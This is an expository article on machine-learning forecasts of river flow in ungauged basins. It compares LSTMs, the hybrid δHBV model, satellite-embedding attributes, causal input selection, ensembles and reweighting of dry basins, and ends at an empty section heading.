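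The correction did change the result for the statistics of past levels. Those statistics remained nearly as useful at withheld wells, so the networks can learn from attributes that describe a well's behaviour in enough detail. Unfortunately, computing them requires years of measurements at the well. The flow duration curves that helped in the withheld regions of the United States also summarised the quantity the network was supposed to predict.

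The German result is probably too pessimistic for rivers. The 108 wells gave the networks few examples of an attribute's effect, and maps provide little information about conditions underground. The networks also processed the attributes in a separate branch from the weather, a design Heudorfer and colleagues later called outdated. In their river study, networks given real attributes did perform slightly better at withheld basins than networks given none.

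### Cutting down half the forest

If a network has learned how forests affect rivers, its predictions should change sensibly when someone changes the forest data it receives. Heudorfer and colleagues tested this on 63 basins where they expected deforestation to increase the flow, because trees return a lot of water to the air and a large review of field experiments had found that rivers carry more water after deforestation. They halved each basin's forest fraction and lowered two measures of leaf cover by 18%, but left the weather data and the trained networks unchanged.

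Predicted flow rose by 6.9% overall, which is the right direction. But it fell in 43% of the basins, and according to the review, a fall had not been seen in any field experiment. Of five copies of the network trained with different random numbers, only two showed a statistically significant rise.

That result counts against using such a network to plan logging or reforestation. It is weaker evidence against using one to forecast flow in ungauged basins, because those forecasts don't require the network to have learned cause and effect. Forests tend to grow where it is wet, so forest cover may correlate with high flow across the training basins even though trees use up water. A network that learned this correlation could predict flow well in a new forested basin and still wrongly predict that felling the trees would reduce it. But the correlation will fail in a region where forest and rainfall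 are related differently, and the forecasts there will be worse too.

### Better descriptions of the land

The networks might learn more from better attributes. Soil and geology maps, for example, rest largely on experts' judgement about what lies between scattered samples, and the usual attributes are single averages over a whole basin. Heudorfer, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Better data or better architecture?*, therefore tried several new descriptions of the same 531 basins, again withholding a random fifth of them at a time.

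The most successful was AlphaEarth, a global dataset of satellite embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent something larger. One way to produce embeddings is to train an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs the input from that layer's output. Suppose the input is the greenness of a patch of land in each month of the year, and the narrow layer holds two numbers. To reconstruct all twelve values, the network might learn on its own to store the average greenness in one number and the difference between summer and winter in the other. Those two numbers are the patch's embedding.

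AlphaEarth compresses images from several satellites, along with other data such as text linked to places, into 64 numbers for each patch of land. Heudorfer and colleagues averaged these numbers over several years and took the median across each basin, giving each basin 64 new attributes. They combined these with elevation and area figures, local weather statistics and the basin's coordinates. The table gives the ordinary LSTM's scores.

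| Attributes | Median NSE at withheld basins |
|---|---|
| None | 0.634 |
| Coordinates only | 0.664 |
| Raw satellite reflectance | 0.668 |
| Weather statistics | 0.673 |
| Elevation and area | 0.678 |
| The usual 27 attributes | 0.696 |
| AlphaEarth embedding | 0.705 |
| AlphaEarth, elevation and area, weather statistics, coordinates | 0.718 |

They also tried two more elaborate networks. One adds a layer that condenses the attributes to 50 numbers before they reach the LSTM, and it gave the best result when used with the full AlphaEarth combination. The abstract gives its score as 0.726 against an earlier 0.69, while the results table and the conclusion give 0.721 against 0.696. The other uses attention, which lets the attributes change how much weight each weather input gets, and it scored 0.714 with the same data.

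The authors conclude that better data matter more than a better architecture. This holds for their best combination, where nearly all of the gain came from the attributes, but it is less clear in general. When they used raw satellite reflectance with the same additions, switching from the ordinary LSTM to the attention network raised the score from 0.694 to 0.715, about as much as the ordinary LSTM gained from the whole AlphaEarth combination. All these differences are small, and a test comparing the best combination's scores with those of the usual setup gave p = 0.072, above the 5% significance level the authors had set.

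Qu and colleagues had found a larger gain from AlphaEarth, which raised their LSTM's score from 0.553 to 0.612 at withheld basins. But their network was simpler and started from a much lower score than that of Heudorfer and colleagues, who gained only 0.009 by replacing the usual attributes with the embedding alone.

A network given only latitude and longitude achieved nearly half the improvement that the usual 27 attributes gave over no attributes, even though coordinates contain no information about slope, soil or trees. The most likely explanation is that most withheld basins still had neighbours in the training set, so the network could predict a river from the rivers around it. These scores may therefore not show how well the network would do in a region missing entirely from the training set. With no nearby basins to learn from, coordinates would help the network little or even mislead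 it.

Adding coordinates at the end raised the score by only 0.003, so they can't explain the success of the AlphaEarth combination by themselves. But a model may well be able to infer roughly where a basin is from the 64 numbers derived from satellite images, and elevation and climate statistics help with that too. The study doesn't include a region-holdout test, which would show how much of the gain depends on neighbouring basins.

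The new attributes also leave out soil and geology, because Heudorfer and colleagues found no datasets for these based only on measurements. They name this as the main gap to fill. Satellite data on vegetation and terrain may give no sign of an underground leak, so the embeddings may not help much where groundwater causes the failure.

### Many inputs or few

The best-scoring combination describes each basin with 111 numbers, and each network trained on about 425 basins. This goes against the earlier worry that more attributes mean more overfitting. Heudorfer and colleagues (2025) had already advised practitioners to use the full set of attributes. They saw no reason to expect a smaller set to do better, since neural networks generally handle redundant inputs well.

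That advice fits random-holdout tests, where extra attributes did no visible harm to forecasts for the typical basin, but it doesn't fit the Southwest. Redundant attributes are harmless only if they relate to the other attributes in new basins as they did in training. Random withholding rarely tests this, because the withheld basins usually combine their attributes in the same way as the training basins.

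Research on unmonitored rivers also supports using fewer inputs, but for another reason. Willard and Varadharajan (2024) predicted daily water temperature at 580 test sites in the United States. The typical error was 1.77°C with weather alone and 1.43 to 1.46°C with weather and site attributes. Using 274 attributes instead of 21 or 25 made practically no difference. River flow, which is unavailable at most unmonitored sites, was also unnecessary.

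The researchers could drop about nine tenths of the attributes without loss. Regions with few gauges often have few other measurements, so a model that needs 21 attributes is easier to use there than one that needs 274. The result doesn't show that the smaller set is safer, because the test sites were not in a region withheld from training. The researchers also needed temperature records from monitored rivers to find out which attributes they could drop. Errors were largest at sites affected by deep groundwater or dams, where the weather has less influence on water temperature.

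In a 2025 talk, Varadharajan, Willard and Ciulla, in *The case for using low-complexity models and ensembling approaches for hydrological predictions*, combined this preference for simple models with averaging. The underlying experiments covered 1,362 sites. The code and data that Willard and Varadharajan released as *Dataset for "Machine Learning Ensembles Can Enhance Hydrologic Predictions and Uncertainty Quantification"* (2025) list six ways of making the members of an ensemble differ:

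- new random starting values
- different training settings
- different random samples of the training data
- different subsets of the inputs
- different kinds of model
- randomly switching off parts of a network when it makes a prediction

Berkeley Lab's *Improving water quality predictions with machine learning* (2025) reports that the ensembles predicted better than single models in every case, including for extremely warm water. Krogh and Vedelsby's result guarantees some improvement over the average member, so the differences between ensembles are more interesting. Varying the inputs and combining different kinds of model worked best, for both ordinary and extreme temperatures. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' findings from their input-selection ensemble.

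XGBoost was the most accurate single method in these experiments, ahead of every deep network. It adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones. Varadharajan and colleagues ask whether such predictions need deep learning at all. The members of the XGBoost ensemble also disagreed less with one another than the deep networks did, which matters to anyone who treats disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

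### Choosing inputs by cause and effect

A modeller might choose inputs by asking which ones cause the outcome, instead of comparing scores. The argument is that causes should still predict the outcome in new places. Heavy rain fills rivers everywhere, but an association such as that between forest and high flow can disappear. If the inputs include all the direct causes, and the way they produce the outcome doesn't change, a model built on them has the smallest worst-case error any model can achieve under large enough changes to the other conditions.

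Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this idea on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In one task, models predicted whether a person has diabetes and were tested on different racial groups from those in training. Based on the medical literature, the researchers put education and past smoking in a strict set of causes. They put obesity and diet in a looser set, since diabetes can also affect them. They left high blood pressure out of both sets because it is more plausibly a result of diabetes.

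In all 16 tasks, models that used every input were more accurate than models restricted to causes of the outcome, both in the groups they had trained on and in new ones. The looser set of causes also did better than the strict one. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy as the others when moved to new groups, and adding effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure, improved predictions there. Methods designed to discover stable causes from the data did no better than the researchers' own selections.

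Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they argue that its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs. A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025), examines three of the tasks where the causal models trailed by the most. In these tasks, many of the supposed causes had the least stable relation to the outcome. In the income-prediction task, for instance, the effects of race and place of birth differed a lot between groups. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt had either mislabelled some inputs or lacked data on other important factors. Many inputs outside the causal sets had a stable relation to the outcome, so leaving them out only discarded information.

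Missing factors are a familiar problem in hydrology. Soil type affects how much rain reaches a river, but its effect depends on the rock below, which the attributes may describe badly. Soil type would therefore pass a test for causal inputs but could still mislead a network in a region with different rock.

Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial case in which the causal choice wins. The outcome is

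y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

where x is the causal input and r stands for the others. In training, s is 1. In testing it is either 1 or −1, so the relation between r and the outcome either stays the same or reverses. The model with all inputs did better when it stayed the same, and the model with x alone did better when it reversed.

It is easy to work out where the advantage changes hands. Let r be a single input, let a and b be 1, and let x, r and the noise be independent with mean 0 and variance 1. With plenty of training data, the full model learns to predict x + r, and the causal model learns to predict x. Their expected squared errors in a new place are then

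full model: 1 + (s − 1)²

causal model: 1 + s²

| Effect of r in the new place (s) | Error of the full model | Error of the causal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (gone) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The full model is better as long as r keeps more than half of its effect. Moderate changes in an input's effect therefore aren't enough to make dropping it worthwhile, which may be why dropping inputs so often reduces accuracy in practice. But the full model also has the largest error in the table, so someone who wants to avoid very large errors could reasonably choose differently from someone who cares about average accuracy.

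An earlier experiment with genes supports the same conclusion. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) describes predicting one gene's activity from that of others after an experimenter had disturbed one of the genes. The researchers chose difficult cases, in which the disturbed gene was a strong predictor but not a cause. In these cases, a model restricted to inputs with a stable relation to the outcome made less severe mistakes than one that pooled all the data. The researchers also tried a model that was given the identity of the disturbed gene, but they note that this information is often unavailable in practice.

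### How many local measurements it takes to choose

In the artificial case, the right choice depends on s, and computing s requires measured outcomes from the new place as well as the inputs. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, worked out how many outcomes are needed. They consider a modeller who has plenty of data from elsewhere, a few measurements from the new place, and several candidate sets of inputs, each with its own linear model.

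The answer depends on the margin Δ, which is the difference in expected squared error between the best candidate and the next best. With M candidates, a careful method needs a number of local measurements n of about

n ≈ log(M)/Δ

up to a constant factor. For three candidates and a margin of 0.1, that is about 11. For a margin of 0.01, it is about 110. Simply picking the candidate with the lowest error on the local data can require far more, on the order of log(M)/Δ², or about 110 and 11,000 in the same two cases.

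Kostin and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better. If the margin is too small for the number of local measurements, no algorithm can reliably match the better candidate, even with only two candidates and unlimited data from other regions.

Real rivers are harder than this in some ways. The calculation assumes independent measurements, but a river's flow today is much like its flow yesterday, so a hundred days in a row contain far less information than a hundred independent measurements. Many days of data from one basin are also little help in judging whether a set of attributes works in the basins around it. And the positive result holds only if the inputs in the new place don't differ too much from those in training, but in data-scarce regions they often do.

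But the worst choices are the easiest to detect. If one set of inputs fails as badly as the full set did in the Southwest while another does reasonably well, a few gauges spread over the region might be enough to reveal such a large difference. Without any gauges, the modeller can't tell which set is better, no matter how much they differ.

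## Averaging models that differ in weather data and in structure

A modeller who can't tell which inputs will work can average several models instead. The input-selection ensemble averaged LSTMs that used different basin attributes. In 2025, Li and colleagues combined LSTMs with δHBV, a hybrid in which a neural network sets the parameters of a conventional water-balance model, and trained each kind of model on three weather datasets. Their ensembles set new records on the CAMELS basins.

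### A bucket model with learned parameters

The conventional part, HBV, dates from the 1970s and takes its name from the water-balance department of a Swedish hydrological office. It treats a basin as a set of stores, or buckets, that fill and drain. Each simulated day goes roughly like this:

1. Precipitation counts as snow if the air is colder than a threshold, and otherwise as rain. On warmer days the snowpack melts, faster the further the temperature is above the threshold.
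2. Rain and meltwater reach the soil, which keeps some of the water and lets the rest drain to groundwater.
3. Water evaporates from the soil, faster when the soil is wet.
4. An upper groundwater store releases a share of its water to the river, with an extra quick flow when it is very full. It also leaks into a lower store, which feeds the river slowly.
5. The model adds up these flows and spreads the total over the following days, because water takes time to travel.

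About 16 numbers, called parameters, control these steps. One of them, β, appears in the rule for the soil:

water drained = (water in soil / capacity of soil)^β × (rain + meltwater)

Suppose the soil can hold 200 mm, β is 2 and 40 mm of rain falls. If the soil is half full, a quarter of the rain, or 10 mm, drains to groundwater and can later reach the river. This rises to 32 mm if the soil is 90% full and falls to 0.4 mm if it is 10% full.

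Hydrologists traditionally adjust the parameters for one river at a time until the simulated flow matches the measured flow, which is impossible without a gauge. In δHBV, an LSTM computes the parameters instead:

parameters = LSTM(weather, attributes)

flow = HBV(weather, parameters)

Training compares only the final flow with measurements, and the network gets no correct values of β to learn from. To pass the error in the flow back to the network, the developers wrote HBV in software that computes the derivative of every step (the δ refers to "differentiable"). In the half-full soil, for example, raising β from 2 to 2.1 cuts the drainage from 10 mm to 9.3 mm. If the predicted flow after the storm was too high, training can change the LSTM's weights so that it outputs a slightly higher β for this basin and for others with similar weather and attributes.

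Most of the parameters stay constant for each basin. In *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025), the model takes these values from the LSTM's output on the last day of the weather series. The network can also give a parameter a new value every day. Li and colleagues did this for three parameters, including β, mainly to improve predictions of high flows.

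### What the water balance rules out

An LSTM can predict any amount of river flow from any amount of rain. HBV conserves water, so over many years its flow is limited to precipitation minus evaporation. For the basin with 150 mm of rain a year in the earlier example of input shift, an LSTM that has never trained on such a dry place might predict 200 mm of flow a year. δHBV can't exceed 150 mm in the long run, and its soil rule will usually keep the flow far below that, because little water drains from dry soil.

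Misleading attributes can also do less harm in δHBV than in an LSTM. Feng and colleagues (2023) point out that an attribute can influence the flow in δHBV only by changing HBV's parameters, while an LSTM mixes attributes with the weather at almost every step of the calculation. A misleading attribute can still give δHBV a bad value of β, but wetter soil will let more water through whatever the value.

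The same accounting makes it hard for δHBV to correct bad weather data. Suppose a basin gets 1,000 mm of precipitation and loses 600 mm to evaporation, but the dataset shows only 900 mm of precipitation. With the right evaporation, the model has 300 mm left for the river instead of 400 mm, so a 10% error in precipitation becomes a 25% error in flow. δHBV can match the true flow only by underestimating evaporation. An LSTM, by contrast, can learn that rivers in the area carry more water than the rainfall data suggest, or that a dataset records storms a day early or late.

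Results from Li and colleagues support this account. In basins where the LSTM beat δHBV on years not used in training, δHBV also tended to gain more from averaging over the weather datasets, so errors in the weather data probably explain part of its weaker performance there. The pattern weakened when Li and colleagues withheld basins or regions from training. They suggest that the LSTM had learned corrections for particular places that didn't carry over to others.

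The water balance doesn't account for groundwater leaks either. HBV's equations, as Li and colleagues list them, have no term for groundwater that crosses from one basin to another. In the earlier example of the porous basin, δHBV would have 400 mm left after evaporation and would send all of it to the river, but the river carries only 250 mm. If the basin had a gauge, training could mask the leak by making the model overstate evaporation, but an ungauged region has no flow measurements to train on.

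*Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs* (2022), the paper that introduced δHBV, notes that HBV's structure also limits its inputs to precipitation, temperature and potential evaporation (how much water would evaporate if the supply were unlimited). An LSTM can use any variable that seems relevant.

### δHBV on its own in withheld regions

At known basins, δHBV scored about the same as an LSTM. Feng and colleagues (2023) tested whether δHBV's built-in physics would matter at other basins. They trained single models rather than ensembles, and ran the random holdout and the seven-region holdout with two of the weather datasets, Maurer and Daymet. This version of δHBV had two parameters that varied from day to day.

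| Test | Weather data | Median NSE, LSTM | Median NSE, δHBV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout | Maurer | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Random holdout | Daymet | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Region holdout | Maurer | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Region holdout | Daymet | 0.55 | 0.62 |

δHBV improved clearly with the Daymet data, while the LSTM hardly benefited. Feng and colleagues suspect that the Maurer precipitation is more biased than Daymet's, which would hurt δHBV more than the LSTM.

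The difference was larger for trends. The researchers computed the ten-year trend in yearly average flow for each basin and compared predicted with observed trends using R², where 1 is a perfect match. With the Maurer data, the LSTM's R² was 0.87 under the random holdout and 0.64 under the region holdout, where δHBV scored 0.88. For trends in high flows, the LSTM fell from 0.76 to 0.27, while δHBV stayed at about 0.77. The LSTM's predictions levelled off in the basins that were getting wetter fastest. δHBV is less able to do this because its water balance has to include the extra rain.

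Maps of β suggest why δHBV lost less accuracy. When Feng and colleagues withheld a region from training, the values the network assigned to that region's basins formed much the same national pattern as when it was included, with some local differences. The network had evidently learned a relation between attributes and parameters that worked fairly well in new places, even though it received 35 attributes. Making the parameters more flexible didn't cause overfitting either, and the versions with daily parameters did slightly better than the version with constant ones.

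δHBV was not better everywhere. In the Southern Great Plains, which have frequent flash floods and karst (rock that water has dissolved into channels and caves), both kinds of model did equally badly. δHBV was also worse at trends in low flows when tested at known basins, probably because its groundwater stores are too simple.

### Six models and three tests

Li and colleagues trained an LSTM and a δHBV on each of three weather datasets (Daymet, NLDAS and Maurer) and combined the predictions of these six members with a simple average. They also trained a merged LSTM that received all three datasets at once. They ran the test on new years once, the random holdout in 10 rounds and the region holdout in 7, and repeated everything with three random seeds, for a total of 378 trained models. All scores are for the same 531 basins.

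| Models averaged | Number of models | New years | Random holdout | Region holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Daymet only | 1 | 0.736 | 0.703 | 0.578 |
| δHBV, Daymet only | 1 | 0.740 | 0.707 | 0.622 |
| LSTM, one per dataset | 3 | 0.808 | 0.768 | 0.656 |
| δHBV, one per dataset | 3 | 0.795 | 0.758 | 0.685 |
| All six | 6 | 0.819 | 0.786 | 0.701 |
| All six, three seeds each | 18 | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.705 |
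| The same, plus merged LSTMs | 21 | 0.829 | 0.791 | 0.702 |

Adding δHBV to an LSTM or to a group of LSTMs raised the median NSE by about 0.02 to 0.03 under the random holdout and by 0.04 to 0.07 under the region holdout, which was the hardest test. For comparison, varying the attributes in the 2020 study raised its score by 0.032 over its all-attribute networks.

Under the region holdout, the three LSTMs scored 0.656 and the three δHBVs scored 0.685, so switching to δHBV alone gives nearly two thirds of the gain from 0.656 to 0.701. Averaging the two kinds of model adds the remaining 0.016. However, a modeller would have to know that δHBV was the better choice, and the three LSTMs beat the three δHBVs in both of the first two tests.

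Pairs of models allow a fairer comparison of the two sources of variety, because the number of models averaged is always the same. Each figure below is the average of the median scores of the three possible pairs.

| Pair | New years | Random holdout | Region holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LSTMs, different weather data | 0.788 | 0.753 | 0.633 |
| Two δHBVs, different weather data | 0.778 | 0.739 | 0.660 |
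| One LSTM and one δHBV, same weather data | 0.791 | 0.729 | 0.633 |

When Li and colleagues averaged only two models, changing the weather data helped about as much as changing the kind of model, and it helped more under the random holdout. This makes sense because precipitation datasets disagree a lot and the flow depends heavily on precipitation. The best results needed both changes, although Li and colleagues emphasise the combination of model types.

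The gains in withheld regions also varied with the level of flow. Going from three LSTMs to all six models cut the median error by about 13% for the lowest 30% of flows and by 9% for the middle range. For the highest 2% of flows, the error fell by less than 1%, from 4.74 to 4.71 mm a day. The six-model ensemble is therefore clearly better for planning water supplies, but on these figures there is little reason to prefer it to three LSTMs for issuing flood warnings.

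Averaging may also flatten peaks. If one model predicts a flood of 10 mm on Tuesday and another predicts it on Wednesday, their average is a flood of about 5 mm on each day. This may be why the three δHBVs had a slightly higher median KGE in withheld regions (0.662) than all six models together (0.650), since KGE is lower for forecasts that vary too little.

There are a few reasons for caution about δHBV's advantage. Li and colleagues trained δHBV on all 671 CAMELS basins but the LSTM on only the 531 they used for testing. They found that training δHBV on the smaller set made little difference on new years, but the extra basins might matter more when a whole region is left out of training. The group that developed δHBV ran both this study and the one from 2023, and two of its members have a financial interest in a company that could benefit from the research, so an independent comparison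 would be useful.

### One merged network or several separate ones

The obvious way to use three weather datasets is to give them all to one LSTM, which can learn which dataset to use and when. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2021) made a strong case for this in *A note on leveraging synergy in multiple meteorological data sets*. They trained LSTMs on each of the same three datasets separately, on each pair, and on all three, averaging ten seeds in every case. When tested on basins used in training, but in new years, the LSTMs given all three datasets reached a median NSE of 0.82, against 0.77 for the best single dataset. In 351 of the 531 basins, they also beat the single dataset that worked best for that basin.

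The researchers also measured how the merged network used each precipitation dataset. They raised the precipitation from zero to its actual value in small steps and added up each dataset's effect on the predicted flow. The network relied on different datasets in different basins. It made little use of the current day's precipitation from the Maurer dataset, probably because the datasets define a day differently. In 325 basins, the Daymet precipitation matched the Maurer data better after a shift of one day.

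Kratzert and colleagues suggested that merging could replace many of the ensembles hydrologists use to handle uncertain weather data. But they compared merging only with averages of a conventional model, SAC-SMA, which scored just 0.705 with all three datasets. They didn't average the LSTMs trained on separate datasets. They also tested only at known basins, where a network can learn the quirks of each dataset at each place.

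Li and colleagues compared averaging three LSTMs, each trained on one weather dataset, with training a single LSTM on the merged datasets. In years not used in training, the average scored 0.808 and the merged model 0.797. They conclude that averaging works better than merging, and that the merged model may have overfitted redundant information. The merged model's score fell to 0.751 under the random holdout and 0.624 under the region holdout.

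However, this comparison is between three networks and one. The study also includes an average of three merged LSTMs trained with different seeds, so three networks can be compared with three.

| Models averaged | New years | Random holdout | Region holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One merged LSTM | 0.797 | 0.751 | 0.624 |
| Three LSTMs, one dataset each | 0.808 | 0.768 | 0.656 |
| Three merged LSTMs | 0.820 | 0.781 | 0.666 |

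Three merged networks score higher than three separate ones in all three tests. Merging also does not appear to make an LSTM unusually fragile. From the test on new years to the test on withheld regions, the score fell by 0.154 for the merged networks and by 0.152 for the separate ones. It fell much less, by 0.116, for the ensemble of six with three seeds. The large drop therefore seems to be a weakness of LSTMs in general, and adding δHBV is what reduced it.

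Adding merged LSTMs to that ensemble of 18 models improved its predictions for new years in known basins but slightly lowered its median NSE in both holdout tests, so a modeller who tested only on known basins would have included them.

A water-balance model can also benefit from several precipitation datasets if they are combined first. Sawadekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Improving differentiable hydrologic modeling with interpretable forcing fusion*, trained a second network to weight the three precipitation datasets, and fed the weighted total into a differentiable model. This greatly improved predictions of flow, especially high flows. The combined precipitation also correlated better with weather-station measurements than any single dataset or the simple average of all three. The best weights varied by region, with NLDAS counting for more in the humid East and Maurer in the mountains.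 Because the network learned these weights from river flow, it is again uncertain how well they transfer to a region without gauges.

### Why more seeds soon stop helping

The earlier formula for an ensemble's expected squared error, b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/M), explains much of this pattern, because adding members shrinks only the last part, (1 − r)s²/M. Averaging three members removes two thirds of the value this part has for a single model, and going from three to ten removes less than another quarter of that value.

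The merged LSTM roughly followed this formula. On new years, its median NSE was about 0.80 with one seed, 0.820 with three and 0.824 with ten. According to the formula, ten seeds remove nine tenths of the error that averaging over seeds can remove. This raised the median NSE by about 0.028, so removing the last tenth would add only about 0.003, and even an unlimited number of merged LSTMs would stop near 0.827. These estimates are approximate because the formula applies to average squared errors, not median scores. The full ensemble, which also contains separate LSTMs and δHBVs, had already passed that level with three seeds, at 0.829, and reached 0.832 with ten.

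Adding a different kind of model can bring the error below the limit because it lowers r, the correlation between the members' deviations. Suppose each model's variance is 4, the deviations of any two LSTMs have a correlation of 0.8, and those of an LSTM and a δHBV have a correlation of 0.4. Leaving bias aside, the average of infinitely many LSTMs has an expected squared error of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The average of one LSTM and one δHBV has an expected squared error of 4 × (0.4 + 0.6/2) = 2.8, which is lower than any number of LSTMs can reach.

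Averaging may also reduce bias. Li and colleagues describe the LSTM as having low bias and high variance, and δHBV as having less variance but possibly more bias, because its equations are fixed. Averaging will cancel part of the bias where the two models err in opposite directions.

Li and colleagues measured how much the members disagreed by computing the ensemble spread, the typical distance of the members' predictions from their average. With different weather data and seeds, the spread was 0.61 for δHBV and 0.72 for the LSTM, and it was larger when they combined both kinds. By Krogh and Vedelsby's result, the square of the spread is exactly the amount by which averaging lowers the members' mean squared error. That is about 0.37 for δHBV and 0.52 for the LSTM. LSTMs therefore gain more from averaging, partly because a single LSTM is less stable to begin with. A large spread is good for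 an ensemble only if the individual members are reasonably accurate, since adding a terrible model also increases the spread. (Whether spread can warn a user of a bad forecast is a separate question.)

Averaging over random seeds is still worthwhile when there is little other variety among the models. Using three seeds raised the merged LSTM's score in withheld regions from 0.624 to 0.666, but raised the six-member ensemble's score only from 0.701 to 0.705.

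### Choosing weights without observations

All the ensembles so far give every model the same weight. This seems wasteful, because one model may be much better than another in a given basin. Li and colleagues estimated how much better unequal weights could be. For each basin, they used an algorithm to search for the six weights that brought the models' weighted average closest to the river's measured flow.

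| Weights | New years | Random holdout | Region holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.705 |
| Fitted to each basin | 0.844 | 0.842 | 0.791 |

Fitted weights bring the median score in withheld regions close to the score that equal weights achieve in randomly withheld basins. But the algorithm fitted the weights to the same test-period measurements used to compute the score, and an ungauged region has no such measurements. The scores with fitted weights also overstate what a real method could achieve with local data, because six weights can partly fit the noise in a single record. Li and colleagues present the weights only to illustrate how much each model could contribute.

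The possible gain from weighting was largest in withheld regions, where the weights are hardest to find. It was 0.086 there, compared with 0.023 on new years. The best weights within a basin were often very unequal, and their pattern across the country changed from one test to another.

Weights borrowed from gauged basins can favour the wrong models in an ungauged region. The three LSTMs did better than the three δHBVs at known basins and under the random holdout, so weights based on those scores would probably favour the LSTMs, but the δHBVs did better in withheld regions. A modeller could get more suitable weights by withholding whole regions among the gauged basins, but still wouldn't know which basins in the new region are exceptions.

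If two unbiased models have independent errors, with expected squared errors of 4 and 1, the best weights are 0.2 and 0.8, which give the combination an expected squared error of 0.8. Equal weights give 1.25. If the modeller reverses the best weights by mistake, the error rises to 2.6. Equal weights are therefore slightly worse than the best ones, but they avoid the much larger loss from favouring the wrong model.

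Equal weights have been hard to beat. Li and colleagues tried several weighting schemes, and a plain average performed best. Kratzert and colleagues also found no improvement over equal weights when they weighted SAC-SMA models by how well they fitted the training period, even though the rivers had long flow records.

### Where both kinds of model fail

The ensemble improved on a single LSTM in almost every basin, and most of all in the central Great Plains and the Midwest, where forecasts were poor. But many basins in the Great Plains still had an NSE of only 0.3 to 0.4. Li and colleagues point out that hydrological models of all kinds have done badly there. Weather stations are sparse in this area, which limits how much combining three weather datasets can help, since all three may have missed the same storm.

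Both kinds of model also performed poorly in arid basins, in basins with very mixed geology, and where people strongly affect the river, for example with dams. None of the attributes in the study describes a dam, and HBV has no equation for one. When a reservoir holds back a spring flood and releases the water in August, both the LSTM and δHBV are likely to predict a flood in spring. Because both models err in the same direction, averaging their predictions leaves most of the error.

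Li and colleagues propose adding data on reservoirs, such as their capacity relative to the river's flow, or a separate component that simulates them. They also want to include more conventional models with learned parameters. *Unified Advances in Differentiable Modeling for High-Performance Operational Streamflow Forecasting* (Lonzarich, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a software framework that already supports a differentiable version of SAC-SMA alongside δHBV. A second water-balance model could cancel errors that come from HBV's particular equations, such as its simple groundwater stores, but it won't help with dams unless it also has information about them.

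## Training more often on dry and snowy basins

Averaging several models leaves most of the error where they all fail in the same way, as they often do in dry basins. A modeller can also try to train a better network. If only a few of the training basins are dry, errors in those basins hardly affect the total error that training minimizes. Oversampling trains the network on the rare basins more often, and loss weighting makes their errors count for more. Sun and colleagues tried one method of each kind after their EvoBench benchmark showed that an LSTM did worst in dry and snowy basins.

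### What tripling a group's weight does

Training reduces a single number, the loss, which for river flow is usually based on squared errors. For two or more groups of basins, the average squared error is

loss = p₁E₁ + p₂E₂ + …

where p is a group's share of the training days and E is the average squared error within that group. Suppose dry basins supply 10% of the days. Tripling their weight changes the balance from 0.1 against 0.9 to 0.3 against 0.9, so dry basins now make up 25% of the total weight. Drawing days from dry basins three times as often has the same effect on average.

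A very simple model might predict that the same fraction of the rain reaches the river everywhere, although the true fraction is 10% in dry basins and 40% in the others. The fraction that minimises the loss is a weighted average of the two, so training more often on dry basins moves the prediction towards 10%.

| Weight of dry basins | Their share of the loss | Fitted fraction | Error in dry basins | Error in other basins |
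|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 37% | 27 points | 3 points |
| 3 | 25% | 32.5% | 22.5 points | 7.5 points |

Forecasts improve for the dry basins but get worse for the others. A more flexible model that takes each basin's dryness as an input could learn both fractions, so choosing the weights would no longer involve this trade-off.

Neither method can help with a kind of basin that is missing from the training data, because there are no examples to emphasise. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, distinguish between two situations. In subpopulation shift, the test data contain the same groups as the training data in different proportions. In domain generalization, they contain new environments. Reweighting can correct the proportions, but it cannot supply data from a new environment. A modeller who needs forecasts for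 a dry region without gauges can only emphasise dry basins elsewhere and hope that those in the region respond to rain in the same way.

### Withholding one type of basin at a time

To test models on unfamiliar basins, Sun and colleagues grouped 162 United States basins with nearly complete flow records into six clusters by their attributes. They withheld each cluster in turn and trained the models on the other five. These are the median NSE scores.

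| Model | Known basins | Basins of a withheld type |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.674 | 0.484 |
| GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | 0.665 | 0.499 |
| Entity-aware LSTM | 0.633 | 0.529 |
| Transformer, which uses attention instead of a running memory | 0.558 | 0.306 |
| HBV, the conventional water-balance model | 0.482 | 0.416 |

The entity-aware LSTM was less accurate than the ordinary LSTM at known basins, but its accuracy dropped about 45% less at withheld ones. An ordinary LSTM can use the attributes in every part of its calculation, while the entity-aware version feeds them only to its input gate, which controls how much new information enters the memory. A misleading attribute therefore has fewer ways to affect the forecast, as in δHBV, where attributes act only through HBV's parameters. This plausibly explains the smaller drop in accuracy, though the benchmark doesn't test it separately.

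A cluster holdout removes the basins most similar to a test basin from training but, unlike a region holdout, can leave that basin's neighbours in. Oversampling could help with a withheld dry region if some dry basins elsewhere remain in training. If the whole dry cluster is withheld, few dry basins remain to oversample.

### Two fixes for the same weakness

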